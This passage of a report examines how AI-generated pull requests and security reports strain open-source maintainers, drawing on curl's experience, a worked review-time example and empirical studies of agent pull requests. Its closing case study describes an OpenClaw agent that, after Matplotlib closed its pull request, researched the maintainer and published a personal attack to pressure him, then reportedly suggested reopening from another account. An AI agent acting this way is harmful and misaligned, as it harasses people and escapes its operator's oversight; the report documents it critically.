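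Balter's agents and the ones Lamb hears from may run on similar models, but Balter decides what his agents work on and when he looks at the result. He knows why each change exists before he reads it. Lamb has to infer the reason from the description of a stranger, who may not know it either. De Icaza's situation is in between, because strangers choose the work, but most of them seem to be users with a real problem.

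Maintainers who have their own agents also depend less on strangers for code. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) finds that AI speeds up maintainers' work, and also mentions a growing list of maintainers who have stopped accepting pull requests. Once an agent can write a small fix in minutes, the main reason left to spend an hour on a newcomer's version is the hope, held by Zig's maintainers, that the newcomer will become a valued contributor. That reason doesn't apply when there is no person behind the pull request.

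These accounts can't establish how common an experience is. Maintainers who have something to say about AI are more likely to write a post or join a two-hour discussion about it than those whose queues have barely changed since 2023. The accounts also can't show that AI caused the overload, since a project may attract more submissions because it has become popular. Maintainers can't reliably tell AI text from a person's, as the mistaken accusation shows, so de Icaza's 80% is an impression. The accounts are better evidence of how a problem works. For example, Lamb's account is enough on its own to show that instant AI replies remove his reason for teaching.

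### curl and the end of its bug bounty

The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, shows the risk of projecting one bad year into the future. The project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security vulnerabilities. A false security report takes maintainers more work than a poor pull request, because they can't safely dismiss it without first checking whether the vulnerability is real.

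Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, counted two AI slop reports in 2023, six in 2024 and 37 in 2025, according to the trade publication LeadDev. At one point he wrote that the project had yet to see a valid AI-assisted security report. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling quotes Stenberg's complaint that reporters make "extreme efforts to argue and insist on their specific current finding" but don't help write a fix. A reporter has good reason to keep arguing if a report may bring in money and generating arguments takes no effort.

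In 2026 curl ended the bounty (Chiang 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). By April, Stenberg said that the slop had stopped and that the project was receiving a growing number of very good reports, almost all made with AI's help (Zorz).

Ending the payments probably helped, since a person with nothing to win has less reason to send in a guess. Improvements in AI tools over the same period probably helped too. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Nesbitt's timeline of events in open source, records that Stenberg had already praised one researcher's AI-assisted bug finding in October 2025, while the bounty was still running. The history of one project isn't enough to separate the two effects. Good reports also create work, because somebody has to fix every real vulnerability.

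Elsewhere the volume may still be growing. The technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated to Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at one time (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

### A week of review in numbers

An example with made-up figures shows how poor submissions crowd out good ones. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for review. That is plausible for a small group of part-timers, such as the three people who make the final decisions on the widely used project in jvt.me's *How much AI can a maintainer get away with using* (2026). Screening a submission takes 15 minutes and shows whether it deserves a full review, which takes 2 hours. For now, assume that screening is always accurate.

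In a quiet week, 10 submissions arrive and 6 are good. Screening takes 2.5 hours and reviewing the good ones takes 12, so the team finishes with time to spare. In a busy week, 40 arrive and 8 are good. Screening now takes 10 hours, which leaves time for only 5 reviews. The team reviews fewer good submissions than in the quiet week, even though it received more. The other 3 wait until the next week, when another 40 submissions arrive.

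With N submissions, the team has time for (20 − N/4) / 2 full reviews. Each extra submission, whatever its quality, therefore takes up an eighth of the time needed for a full review, and 80 submissions leave no time for reviews. The table shows variations on the busy week.

| Variation | Submissions screened | Good ones among them | Hours before full reviews | Good ones reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
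| Busy week, no changes | 40 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 16 refused senders argue | 40 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Cap: first 20 only | 20 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Cap: first 30 only | 30 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Cap: one per person | 12 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| AI cuts screening to 5 minutes | 40 | 8 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Same, but the AI makes mistakes | 40 | 8 | 3.3 | 3 or 4 |

Answering objections leaves less time for review. If half of the 32 refused senders object and each objection takes 15 minutes to read and answer, the team loses another 4 hours and completes only 3 reviews, even if no sender is rude or threatening.

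Explaining refusals might prevent some of these arguments, since an unexplained refusal is a common trigger of conflict between people. But at 5 minutes each, 32 explanations take 2 hours and 40 minutes, so they save time only if they prevent at least 11 of the 16 arguments. An overloaded team may reasonably decide not to give them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests they closed or marked as slop. The number of these pull requests peaked in May 2026.

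A cap on submissions can cause the team to review fewer good ones than it would without a cap. If the team reviews only the first 20 and turns the rest away unread, it will on average see only 4 of the 8 good ones and have 7 hours left over. A cap of 30 does better because it roughly matches what the team can handle.

Limiting how many submissions each person can make works even better. Suppose the 8 good submissions come from 8 people and the other 32 come from 4 people who sent 8 each. With a limit of one per person, the team screens 12 submissions and has time to review all the good ones. DataFusion introduced limits on open pull requests after contributors sent ten or more in a day. Such a limit works only if the people who send the most are also the least careful and don't open more accounts.

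AI-assisted screening, at 5 minutes a submission, also leaves the team time to review all 8 good submissions if the AI sorts them correctly. But suppose it wrongly rejects 2 of them and lets through 8 of the 32 poor ones, which reviewers recognize as poor only during a full review. The team then has 14 submissions to choose from and time to review 8. On average, 3 or 4 of those will be good, fewer than with slow, accurate screening. De Icaza avoids this problem by using AI to inform his own reading of a patch instead of letting it reject patches. If AI shortened full reviews by 40%, roughly the saving that survey respondents reported, the team could screen all 40 submissions by hand and still review the 8 good ones.

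Faster review may also attract more submissions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its introduction in 2025. Pull requests and review work rose sharply at first. Later, contributions from people declined while those from bots stayed high. Reviews of people's pull requests got faster, but bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. The researchers conclude that the tool increased the overall burden. In the example, if 5-minute screening drew 80 submissions with the same 8 good ones, the team would complete 6 reviews instead of 8.

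Better submissions alone wouldn't solve the problem. If all 40 were good and the team trusted them enough to skip screening, it could still review only 10. curl is in roughly this position now that its security reports have improved.

The example also treats the 20 hours as fixed, but maintainers can leave. If the team's time falls by a fifth, to 16 hours, the number of reviews in a busy week drops from 5 to 3, because screening still takes 10 hours. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economics paper with a formal model, examines why maintainers offer their time at all. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language requests. The AI often builds on open-source libraries, so its user may never read a library's documentation, report a bug or find out who made it. Such contacts bring maintainers customers, recognition and new contributors. In the model, AI makes software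 cheaper to build but also reduces the engagement that keeps people contributing for free. The paper proposes sending money to maintainers by other routes, such as payments through the platforms, rather than slowing AI down.

Their conclusion depends on how much maintainers rely on contact with users. It fits companies that sell services around free software and the EuroPython group, who missed the people. It fits Balter less well, because AI made his plugin easier to maintain and more fun to work on. Payments might also have little effect on the 16% of maintainers in Tidelift's survey who were unpaid and did not want pay.

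### Effort as a signal

The effort of contributing once distinguished committed contributors and spared maintainers much of the screening. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, the web developer Frank Wiles (2026) calls this effort "a natural gating mechanism". Many people who cared little never submitted anything, and those who did often showed their lack of care through a thin description or missing tests.

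Economists call such effort a signal. It helps reviewers identify good submissions only if careless people are less willing to make it than serious ones. In the busy week above, 8 of 40 submissions are good. Suppose that 80% of the good ones and 10% of the others come with a long, careful description. About 10 submissions then have one, and two-thirds of those are good, so a reviewer who starts with them will spend most of her time on good submissions. If a model writes a careful description for everybody, all 40 have one and only a fifth are good, so she can't use the descriptions to choose where to start.

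It also takes longer to read. Lamb gets long descriptions that cover the code in detail but include little about the problem it is meant to solve. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, similarly reports that reviewers increasingly face submissions that look clean at first glance but were written without proper tests or an understanding of the project's design. Reviewers have to read the code to find these flaws, when a glance at the description used to save them that work.

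The old barrier also kept out capable people, and some of them, like de Icaza's users, can now contribute. But reviewers still need some way to decide what to read first, and Lamb now looks at the sender rather than the submission. He plans to give priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, changes that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He admits that newcomers will find it hard to build a record if nobody reviews their work, but trusts that motivated ones will manage.

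Agents can produce some of this evidence too. Maintainers at EuroPython described "karma farming", in which people open many pull requests on well-known projects to improve their profiles. Wasser has also heard, though only as hearsay, of agent accounts that build up trust with valid contributions before their operators use them to do harm. She recently banned an account that she thought was clearly an agent. It had commented on issues and submitted dozens of pull requests to her project within hours, while a person would normally need weeks or months to become so visible. Proof that someone uses the software is probably harder to fake, because it involves details of a real problem. But de Icaza once found a copy of SwiftTerm in which somebody had set an agent to fix every open issue. A patch from that agent would have cited a real problem, even though the sender had never had it.

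Automated reminders also make persistence a less reliable sign of need. A person who asked about a patch three times over two months probably needed it, and a maintainer could take that into account, but three scheduled reminders from an agent are not evidence of such a need. A maintainer who learns to ignore these messages saves time but will also miss the user who is still waiting for a fix.

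## What repository records show about pull requests from agents

Maintainers who write about AI submissions tend to have strong feelings about them, but GitHub's public records also cover the uneventful cases. Researchers have used these records to follow tens of thousands of agents' pull requests from opening to merge or closure. The records are good evidence of what maintainers merged, weaker evidence of how much work reviewers did, and still weaker evidence of how senders behaved after a refusal.

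### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Most of the studies use AIDev, a dataset introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built it by searching GitHub for marks that five coding agents leave. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and the code editor Cursor put their changes on a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) whose name starts with the agent's name. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author. The search starts between December 2024 and May 2025, depending on the agent.

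The current version of the dataset described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) has 932,791 pull requests from coding agents and ends on 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because only this subset includes reviews and comments. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the subset, and Claude Code opened only 459, or about 1.4%.

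The search misses every other agent, and it misses these five if a developer renames the branch or deletes the co-author line. An OpenClaw agent with an ordinary-looking account would leave none of the marks it looks for. Researchers therefore can't use AIDev to count the uninvited autonomous agents that send pull requests, or to study how they behave. Some of these agents' pull requests may even be in the samples that researchers label "human". In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, which uses newer data up to September 2026, Farrag (2026) says that the human group strictly means pull requests without detected agent markers.

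Many of the agents detected in AIDev work for someone the project already knows. Pull requests from Codex and Claude Code, and most of those from Cursor, appear under the developer's own account. In Farrag's data, such pull requests received 53% of reviewers' comments on agents' work. For Claude Code, 43% of the comments were on pull requests by a project owner, member or collaborator. These people can answer questions and have a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous operator.

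AIDev also describes the agents of early and mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so its merge rates are poor evidence about the code agents write in late 2026. Its findings on how people handle agents' pull requests may stay relevant longer because they depend less on the model.

### The same people with and without an agent

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared pull requests containing the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" with pull requests that the same people sent to the same projects without it. The first group came from the tool's first two months, February to April 2025, and the second went back as far as April 2024. They sampled equal numbers, 567 of each kind, from 157 projects.

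Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The median time to merge was a little over an hour for both groups. Maintainers merged 54.9% of the accepted Claude Code pull requests without revision, compared with 58.5% of the others, and the revised ones needed similar amounts of rework in both groups. Nearly half of the revised Claude Code pull requests needed a bug fix. Claude Code pull requests had longer descriptions, with a median of 355 words compared with 56, and 40% of these pull requests combined several purposes, compared with 12% of the others.

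This design controls for the difference between a trusted contributor and a stranger, which matters a lot in studies of review between people. But it provides little evidence about strangers. The researchers dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests because they couldn't find enough matching work by the same author, so people who contributed to a project only with an agent are probably underrepresented. The comparison also doesn't control for the type of task. In a hand-checked sample of merged pull requests, 18.8% of Claude Code's involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the others.

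Maintainers closed 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests without explanation. In 11 cases the project had chosen a different solution, and 5 pull requests were opened only to trigger the automated tests. Only one failed for lack of confidence in AI-generated code, and its author closed it.

People's pull requests are also often rejected without explanation. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 62.4% of the rejected pull requests it sampled from people. For agents, the share ranged from 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code to 82.6% for Codex and Cursor. An agent that complained it was given no reason would often be right, but it would have little basis for calling this discrimination.

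### Why merge rates disagree

Merge rates vary more from one agent to another than between agents and people. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) calculated them for each type of task in the 100-star subset. Averaged over task types, the rate was 0.83 for Codex, 0.67 for Cursor, 0.66 for Claude Code, 0.55 for Devin and 0.45 for Copilot. Rates for documentation were high, at 0.92 for Codex and 0.61 for Copilot, compared with 0.81 and 0.38 for new features. Codex had a higher rate than Copilot on every type of task, so a different mix of tasks doesn't explain the gap.

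Some of the gap may come from how people use the two agents. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, which then opens the pull request itself. Its failed attempts are therefore public. A developer using Codex may be able to discard a bad attempt before opening a pull request under their own name. Copilot's low rate is poor evidence that maintainers reject unwanted AI contributions, because somebody in the project had asked for many of these changes.

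The same agent can also have very different merge rates in different samples. The table compares three samples, with percentages rounded. The first two columns use the first version of AIDev, limited to projects with at least 500 stars. The third uses the later 100-star subset and a sample of people's pull requests from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026). The fourth uses the comparison by Watanabe and colleagues.

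| Sender | 500+ stars, all | 500+ stars, open ones left out | 100+ stars, all | Same authors, open ones left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| Codex | 65% | 75% | 83% | – |
| Copilot | 38% | 54% | 43% | – |
| Claude Code | 53% | 62% | 59% | 84% |

Excluding open pull requests raises every merge rate, and Copilot's the most, because almost 30% of its pull requests were still open. The choice of projects also affects the rates. Codex has a lower merge rate than people in projects with at least 500 stars but a higher one in the larger sample, which adds less popular projects and several more weeks. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Bhavnagri that found that more popular repositories merge agents' pull requests less often. Differences in who submitted the pull requests probably explain much of the rise for Claude Code from 62% to 84%, since Watanabe and colleagues included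 only people who had also contributed without Claude Code.

Averages can mislead in other ways. Claude Code's average of 0.66 gives its 8 pull requests about build settings the same weight as its 250 about new features. If every pull request counts equally, the rate is 59%. Codex also dominates the dataset, so combined figures for AI pull requests in this subset mostly reflect Codex. The merge rate for all five agents together is 71%, but only 51% without Codex.

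Even if merge rates were perfectly comparable, they would not measure how much work reviewers did or how senders behaved. A pull request that a maintainer spent two evenings repairing counts as merged, just like one accepted at a glance, and an unmerged one is recorded the same way whether its sender thanked the maintainer or insulted them.

### Effort and what happens after the merge

Written comments are one sign of reviewers' effort, but most pull requests from agents have none. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests in the 100-star subset, and on 98.2% of those from Codex. In the first version of AIDev, half of the Codex pull requests that maintainers accepted were merged within 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for people's. The reviewers may have trusted the developer, tested the change on their own machines, or not read it properly. Li and colleagues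 found no recorded review on 75% of people's pull requests, compared with 58% of agents', so merging without written review was already common.

Kraishan studied 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025, 4,027 of them by people, and checked whether merged changes were reverted (undone) within 90 days. Kraishan found reverts for 11.5% of people's merged pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents did not differ measurably from people. Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a pattern associated with security flaws, such as a password written into the code (2.9% compared with 4.6%). Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people, so they had more room for such patterns.

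These results count against the fear that agents would fill projects with code that soon has to be removed, at least for code that had passed review. The measure of reverts is rough, though, because Kraishan searched for revert-like messages in later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This can count the reversal of somebody else's change to the same file, and it misses faulty code that a maintainer rewrote without mentioning a revert. Ninety days is also a short time for problems with a project's design to appear.

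Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews before merging, an average of 3.6 each. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, possibly because of their size. Their median wait was 12.6 hours, compared with 1 to 4 hours for the other agents. These figures exclude the many pull requests with no recorded review, and Kraishan had no comparable review records for people's pull requests.

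*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues on 278,790 review conversations. Reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI had written the code than when a person had. The increase is modest for one pull request, but extra rounds were the part of a slow review that seemed to frustrate developers at Google most. Reviewers don't seem to spend the extra rounds explaining the project. In Farrag's data, 6.5% of comments on agents' pull requests pointed to existing code outside the change, with no clear difference from people's pull requests in the same projects.

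*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners experienced in code review. Respondents did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to refuse a pull request. They wanted a limited change, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Reviewers with many pull requests waiting may not act as they say they would in a survey, and there are signs that contributors they don't know now have a harder time. The paper cites Afroz and colleagues, who studied 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without the influx of AI contributions.

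### When bots do the reviewing

Maintainers can also let an AI read the code first. In repositories that adopt coding agents, automated reviews already outnumber human ones, according to work by He and colleagues cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop review" when an AI reviews a change written by an AI, even if a person also reviews it. The two AIs often come from the same company. In the first version of AIDev, Copilot's reviewer wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. An AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of mistakes as a coding agent from the same company.

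Maintainers merge agents' pull requests less often when only bots review them than when only people do. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at agents' pull requests that had review comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only bots had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The paper concludes that review bots should assist people and not replace them.

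That is sensible advice, but the comparison doesn't show that human review would have gotten the other pull requests merged. A fifth of the pull requests that only bots had commented on were still open, twice the share among those that people had commented on. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests from agents by hand and found that 38% had never received meaningful attention from a human reviewer. The low merge rate where only bots commented may therefore reflect maintainers' lack of interest more than bad advice from bots.

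A different sample supports this reading. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,532 pull requests with bot comments, including those that people had also reviewed. Maintainers merged 67% of them, about the same as the human-only figure above. So a bot's comment doesn't seem to make a merge much less likely if a person may also take an interest in the pull request.

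Bot reviews can create work for developers. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 31,073 comments by the review bot CodeRabbit. Developers rejected 56.3% of them, some because they were wrong and others because they were redundant or outside the scope of the change. Someone has to read a comment before rejecting it, and that is often a core developer who is already overloaded. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,791 review comments by agents and found that core developers dealt with most of the resolved comments. Fatima and colleagues found that pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge. The correlation is weak, and difficult changes may both attract more comments and take longer to merge.

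### Pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop

AIDev selects pull requests that carry marks left by agents, regardless of what maintainers thought of the pull requests. In November 2026, Vanderose and two co-authors instead looked for pull requests that maintainers had called slop, whether or not the sender admitted using AI. This method can find pull requests from strangers and undisclosed AI use, which AIDev tends to miss, but it relies on the maintainers' judgement that an AI was involved.

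The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or in a label. Maintainers often rename a pull request this way when they close it. After the researchers removed 173 false matches by hand, 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 accounts remained.

The first pull request that a maintainer closed using the word "slop" dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were at most five a month. The number rose to 13 in September 2025 and 50 in October, fell back for the rest of the year, and peaked at 342 in May 2026. It then levelled off, at 327 in June and 335 in July, the last two months of data. Part of the rise may reflect a change in vocabulary, because maintainers who didn't yet know the word would have closed the same pull requests without using it.

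Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and half of those had four or fewer. Two projects received 42% of the total. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, had 291. The count is a minimum, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them and some delete them. Still, it suggests that the problem is very uneven, so maintainers of busy and quiet projects can give opposite but accurate accounts of AI contributions.

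Most of the flagged pull requests were small, with a median of two files changed, the same as in the ordinary pull requests that Gousios and colleagues counted in 2014. Two-thirds mentioned a related issue, so a link to a real problem does little to separate good submissions from bad ones. Only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, and 27 were still open when the researchers collected them. The other 1,748 were closed without being merged. They stayed open for 3.25 days on average, but half were closed within about six and a half hours. Bots closed only 5.9%, so people did most of this work.

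According to the paper's abstract, maintainers gave no reason for most refusals, but the paper's detailed count shows no reason for 439 of 1,779, about a quarter. Of those 439 unexplained refusals, 339 were in transformers and click. In the other projects, maintainers left only about a tenth of refusals unexplained. This is consistent with people no longer explaining refusals when there are too many, though a project may also have decided not to argue with senders of agent pull requests.

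When maintainers did give a reason, they most often said that the pull request broke the project's AI policy (141 cases), made changes that made no sense to them (122), or looked AI-made (117). They called 92 changes pointless, closed 76 as duplicates, and pointed to failed builds in 42. Only nine objected to AI contributions on principle. An honest contributor whose pull request is rejected for looking AI-made has no specific mistake to correct, whereas a failed build or a duplicate can be checked and fixed.

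### How senders respond to reviewers

Researchers have written much less about how agents respond to criticism than about whether maintainers merge their code. One reason is that the records often don't show whether a developer wrote a reply or pasted it from an agent. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, Claude was credited as co-author in 41% of the Claude Code pull requests that needed revision, so at least some of the responses to review were joint work.

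Most of the failures that researchers have recorded involve silence or misunderstanding. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests almost immediately. It also reports on "ghosting", in which a reviewer gives feedback and the sender never follows up. The exact rate is uncertain because the paper gives it as 3.8% of rejected pull requests with human feedback in one place and 10% in another. Large changes submitted without a plan were the most likely to end in ghosting. Only 13 of the 600 rejections in the hand-sorted sample were due to licence problems or the agent's failure to follow reviewers' instructions.

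Ghosting wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't put pressure on them. The operator may also be responsible for it, since some agents in AIDev could not respond to review comments and others would have needed a person to restart them. An agent that runs every 30 minutes and checks its notifications is less likely to drop a conversation, which helps a reviewer who wants a fix but is worse for one who has rejected the pull request.

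These reviews are mostly calm in tone. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers' comments on Copilot's pull requests were mostly neutral, and that Claude Code's pull requests drew the highest share of positive comments. Fatima and colleagues rated 99.8% of AI reviewers' comments as civil, though a civil comment can still put pressure on someone.

The slop study comes closest to counting disputes after a refusal. Senders protested in 4.1% of cases, or about 73 pull requests. Protests included questioning the decision, denying the use of AI, asking to reopen the pull request and lashing out at the maintainers. The study doesn't report how many senders did each, or whether a person or an agent wrote the protest. Much of this is legitimate argument, so the share of hostile replies must be lower. For a project like transformers, even a rate as low as 4% would mean about 18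 disputes.

Like the studies of quarrels between people, these studies leave out what happens outside the project's records. If a maintainer closed an agent's pull request and the agent didn't reply there but attacked the maintainer on a blog, AIDev would show only an unmerged pull request.

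## The matplotlib case: an agent attacks a maintainer who refused its code

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, closed pull request 31132 because an AI agent had sent it. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun, responded by publishing about 1,100 words attacking him on its blog. The evidence comes from the agent's posts, Shambaugh's own investigation and an anonymous statement by the operator. GitHub's activity records allow a partial check on all three.

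### The pull request and the refusal

Matplotlib combines arrays of numbers with column_stack, a function from the numerical library NumPy that interleaves the arrays' elements in memory. The agent replaced it with a function that copies each array in one piece, and then swapped the rows and columns of the result, which takes almost no time. Rathbun (2026), in *Two Hours of War*, reported that this cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or by 36%. At that rate, saving one second would take about 134,000 calls.

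The agent's first attempt failed. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a calm post dated 10 February, describes a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function in 20 files. The replacement works only if the arrays have compatible shapes, so the project's automated tests failed almost immediately. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. (The agent's later post mentions only three places in three files.) The agent listed lessons a reviewer might teach a newcomer, such as testing before submitting, and planned to look for more "good first issue" tasks.

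Shambaugh (2026) calls the closure routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title. He had found the possible speed-up himself, and he says he spent longer writing up the issue, describing the solution and measuring the gain than he would have needed to make the change. He did this so that a beginner could learn from a real task, and an agent would not benefit from it in the same way.

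The maintainer closed the pull request, noting that Rathbun's website identified Rathbun as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was "intended for human contributors". Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, added that Matplotlib expects whoever runs an agent to review its code, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a timeline compiled within days of the events.

After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to merge, whoever had submitted it. A reader named John, commenting on Shambaugh's blog, objected that a human beginner would also have wasted their time on this issue, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code on its performance. The first point is fair, but the second relies on hindsight. The maintainers only reached that conclusion later, and checking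 the performance first would have taken review time for a submission the project didn't accept anyway.

### A post about the reviewer

The agent titled its reply "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it under the closed pull request. Accounts differ on how soon after the refusal the agent published it. Longterm Wiki gives 30 to 40 minutes. GitHub's records put the upper limit at eight hours, because the agent opened the pull request and published the attack within the first eight hours of one continuous stretch of activity.

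The agent first gathered material about Shambaugh. Under the heading "Research the target", it later listed the commands it had used to fetch his GitHub profile and search his contributions. The search found at least seven merged performance improvements, including one with a gain of 25%. The agent presented this as hypocrisy, because Matplotlib had accepted his 25% improvement and refused its 36% one. But Shambaugh had not refused the change because the gain was too small, so the comparison is irrelevant to the reason he gave. According to Longterm Wiki, the post also mentioned his personal blog and hobby projects, including computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device. These have nothing to do with the code, but mentioning them shows a reviewer that the sender has been looking into his life.

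The post also gave the agent's explanation for Shambaugh's refusal: "It's insecurity, plain and simple." It described him as threatened by a machine that could do his work, wondering about his own value, and protecting his "little fiefdom". Studies of code review between people found that authors who get no justification sometimes invent a story about the reviewer's motives. Shambaugh had given a justification, and the agent produced such a story anyway. This kind of accusation is hard to rebut, because nobody else can check what he privately fears. Shambaugh also says that the post presented invented details as facts.

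The charge of discrimination had a better basis. As the agent said, Shambaugh closed the pull request because an AI agent had sent it, without reviewing the code. But the agent then called this prejudice and turned a rule about one beginner's task into a question of justice for all AI contributors. Someone who reads only the post will probably picture a good patch and a bigoted reviewer. The project's reasons for reserving the task for a person are in the GitHub discussion, which takes more effort to find and read.

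Finally, the agent made a demand. In its comment on the closed pull request, it told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder" and linked to its post, so he could see both what it wanted and what it had done because he refused. The agent didn't offer to take the post down if he reopened the pull request, so the attack was partly retaliation for a decision already made. It was also coercive pressure, because the agent was still asking for a different decision and planned to take further steps. In its second post, it said it intended to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents.

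An appeal to other maintainers would have been legitimate on its own, as would a comment that pointed to the benchmark and asked them to reconsider. Without everything about Shambaugh, the post is roughly that comment and would have fitted in a few lines.

The second post makes the purpose of the research plain. In it, the agent calls the attack a "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. A language model's description of its own conduct isn't always accurate, and these words don't establish that the agent had a grievance in any human sense, but they match the commands it ran and the text it published.

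Shambaugh describes himself as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". People download Matplotlib about 130 million times a month, so someone who can bully its maintainers could get harmful code onto many computers. In this case, the dispute was over a few microseconds and the code was harmless. Matplotlib's two-approval rule would also have provided some protection even if Shambaugh had given in.

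### Reactions, an apology and more submissions

Most people who reacted on GitHub sided with Shambaugh. The agent's comment received 245 thumbs-down, 59 laughs and 7 thumbs-up, by Longterm Wiki's count. One maintainer, Jess Klymak, wrote, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." The maintainers locked the discussion after more than 180 comments.

The agent apologised on 11 February, which is also the date on the attack post. It conceded in the discussion that its response had been "inappropriate and personal", and published a third post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", in which it acknowledged breaking the project's code of conduct. Longterm Wiki reports that someone removed or renamed the original post, but Shambaugh says that it stayed up after the apology.

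Such a quick apology is unusual. In the earlier studies, people who had written something toxic mostly just stopped posting. But a person who apologises in public usually feels some embarrassment, and so has a reason to avoid having to apologise again. The agent could write the apology as easily as the attack, and whether it would behave differently next time depended on what was in its files and what its operator told it.

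The agent kept submitting code to other projects after the apology. The programmer Willison (2026) noted this soon afterward, and Shambaugh was still reporting new submissions the following week. At PySCF, a chemistry library, a maintainer suggested blocking the account. Longterm Wiki also reports that the agent had suggested closing the pull request and reopening it from a different account. That would have been deceptive, but the evidence is weaker than for the post because the wiki's source is a Hacker News forum discussion.

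The attack had more success with readers outside GitHub. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet supported the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of his account or the full discussion. The comments he saw weren't a representative sample, and the target of an attack may notice hostile comments more. But the pattern makes sense, since the post takes a few minutes to read and much longer to check.

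Within days of the attack, the trusted news site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated them.

Shambaugh was better prepared than most people. He knew the author was an agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He understood how OpenClaw worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and had hours free that day to write a reply. A maintainer without these advantages might have found it much harder to refuse the next agent.

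### The persona file and the operator's account

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could help scientific software projects by finding bugs, fixing them and opening pull requests. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent did.

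By this account, the operator supervised the agent very little. The operator had told it to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders to check mentions, find repositories, open pull requests and answer comments. It was also told to blog often, so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reactions, the operator told it, "you should act more professional."

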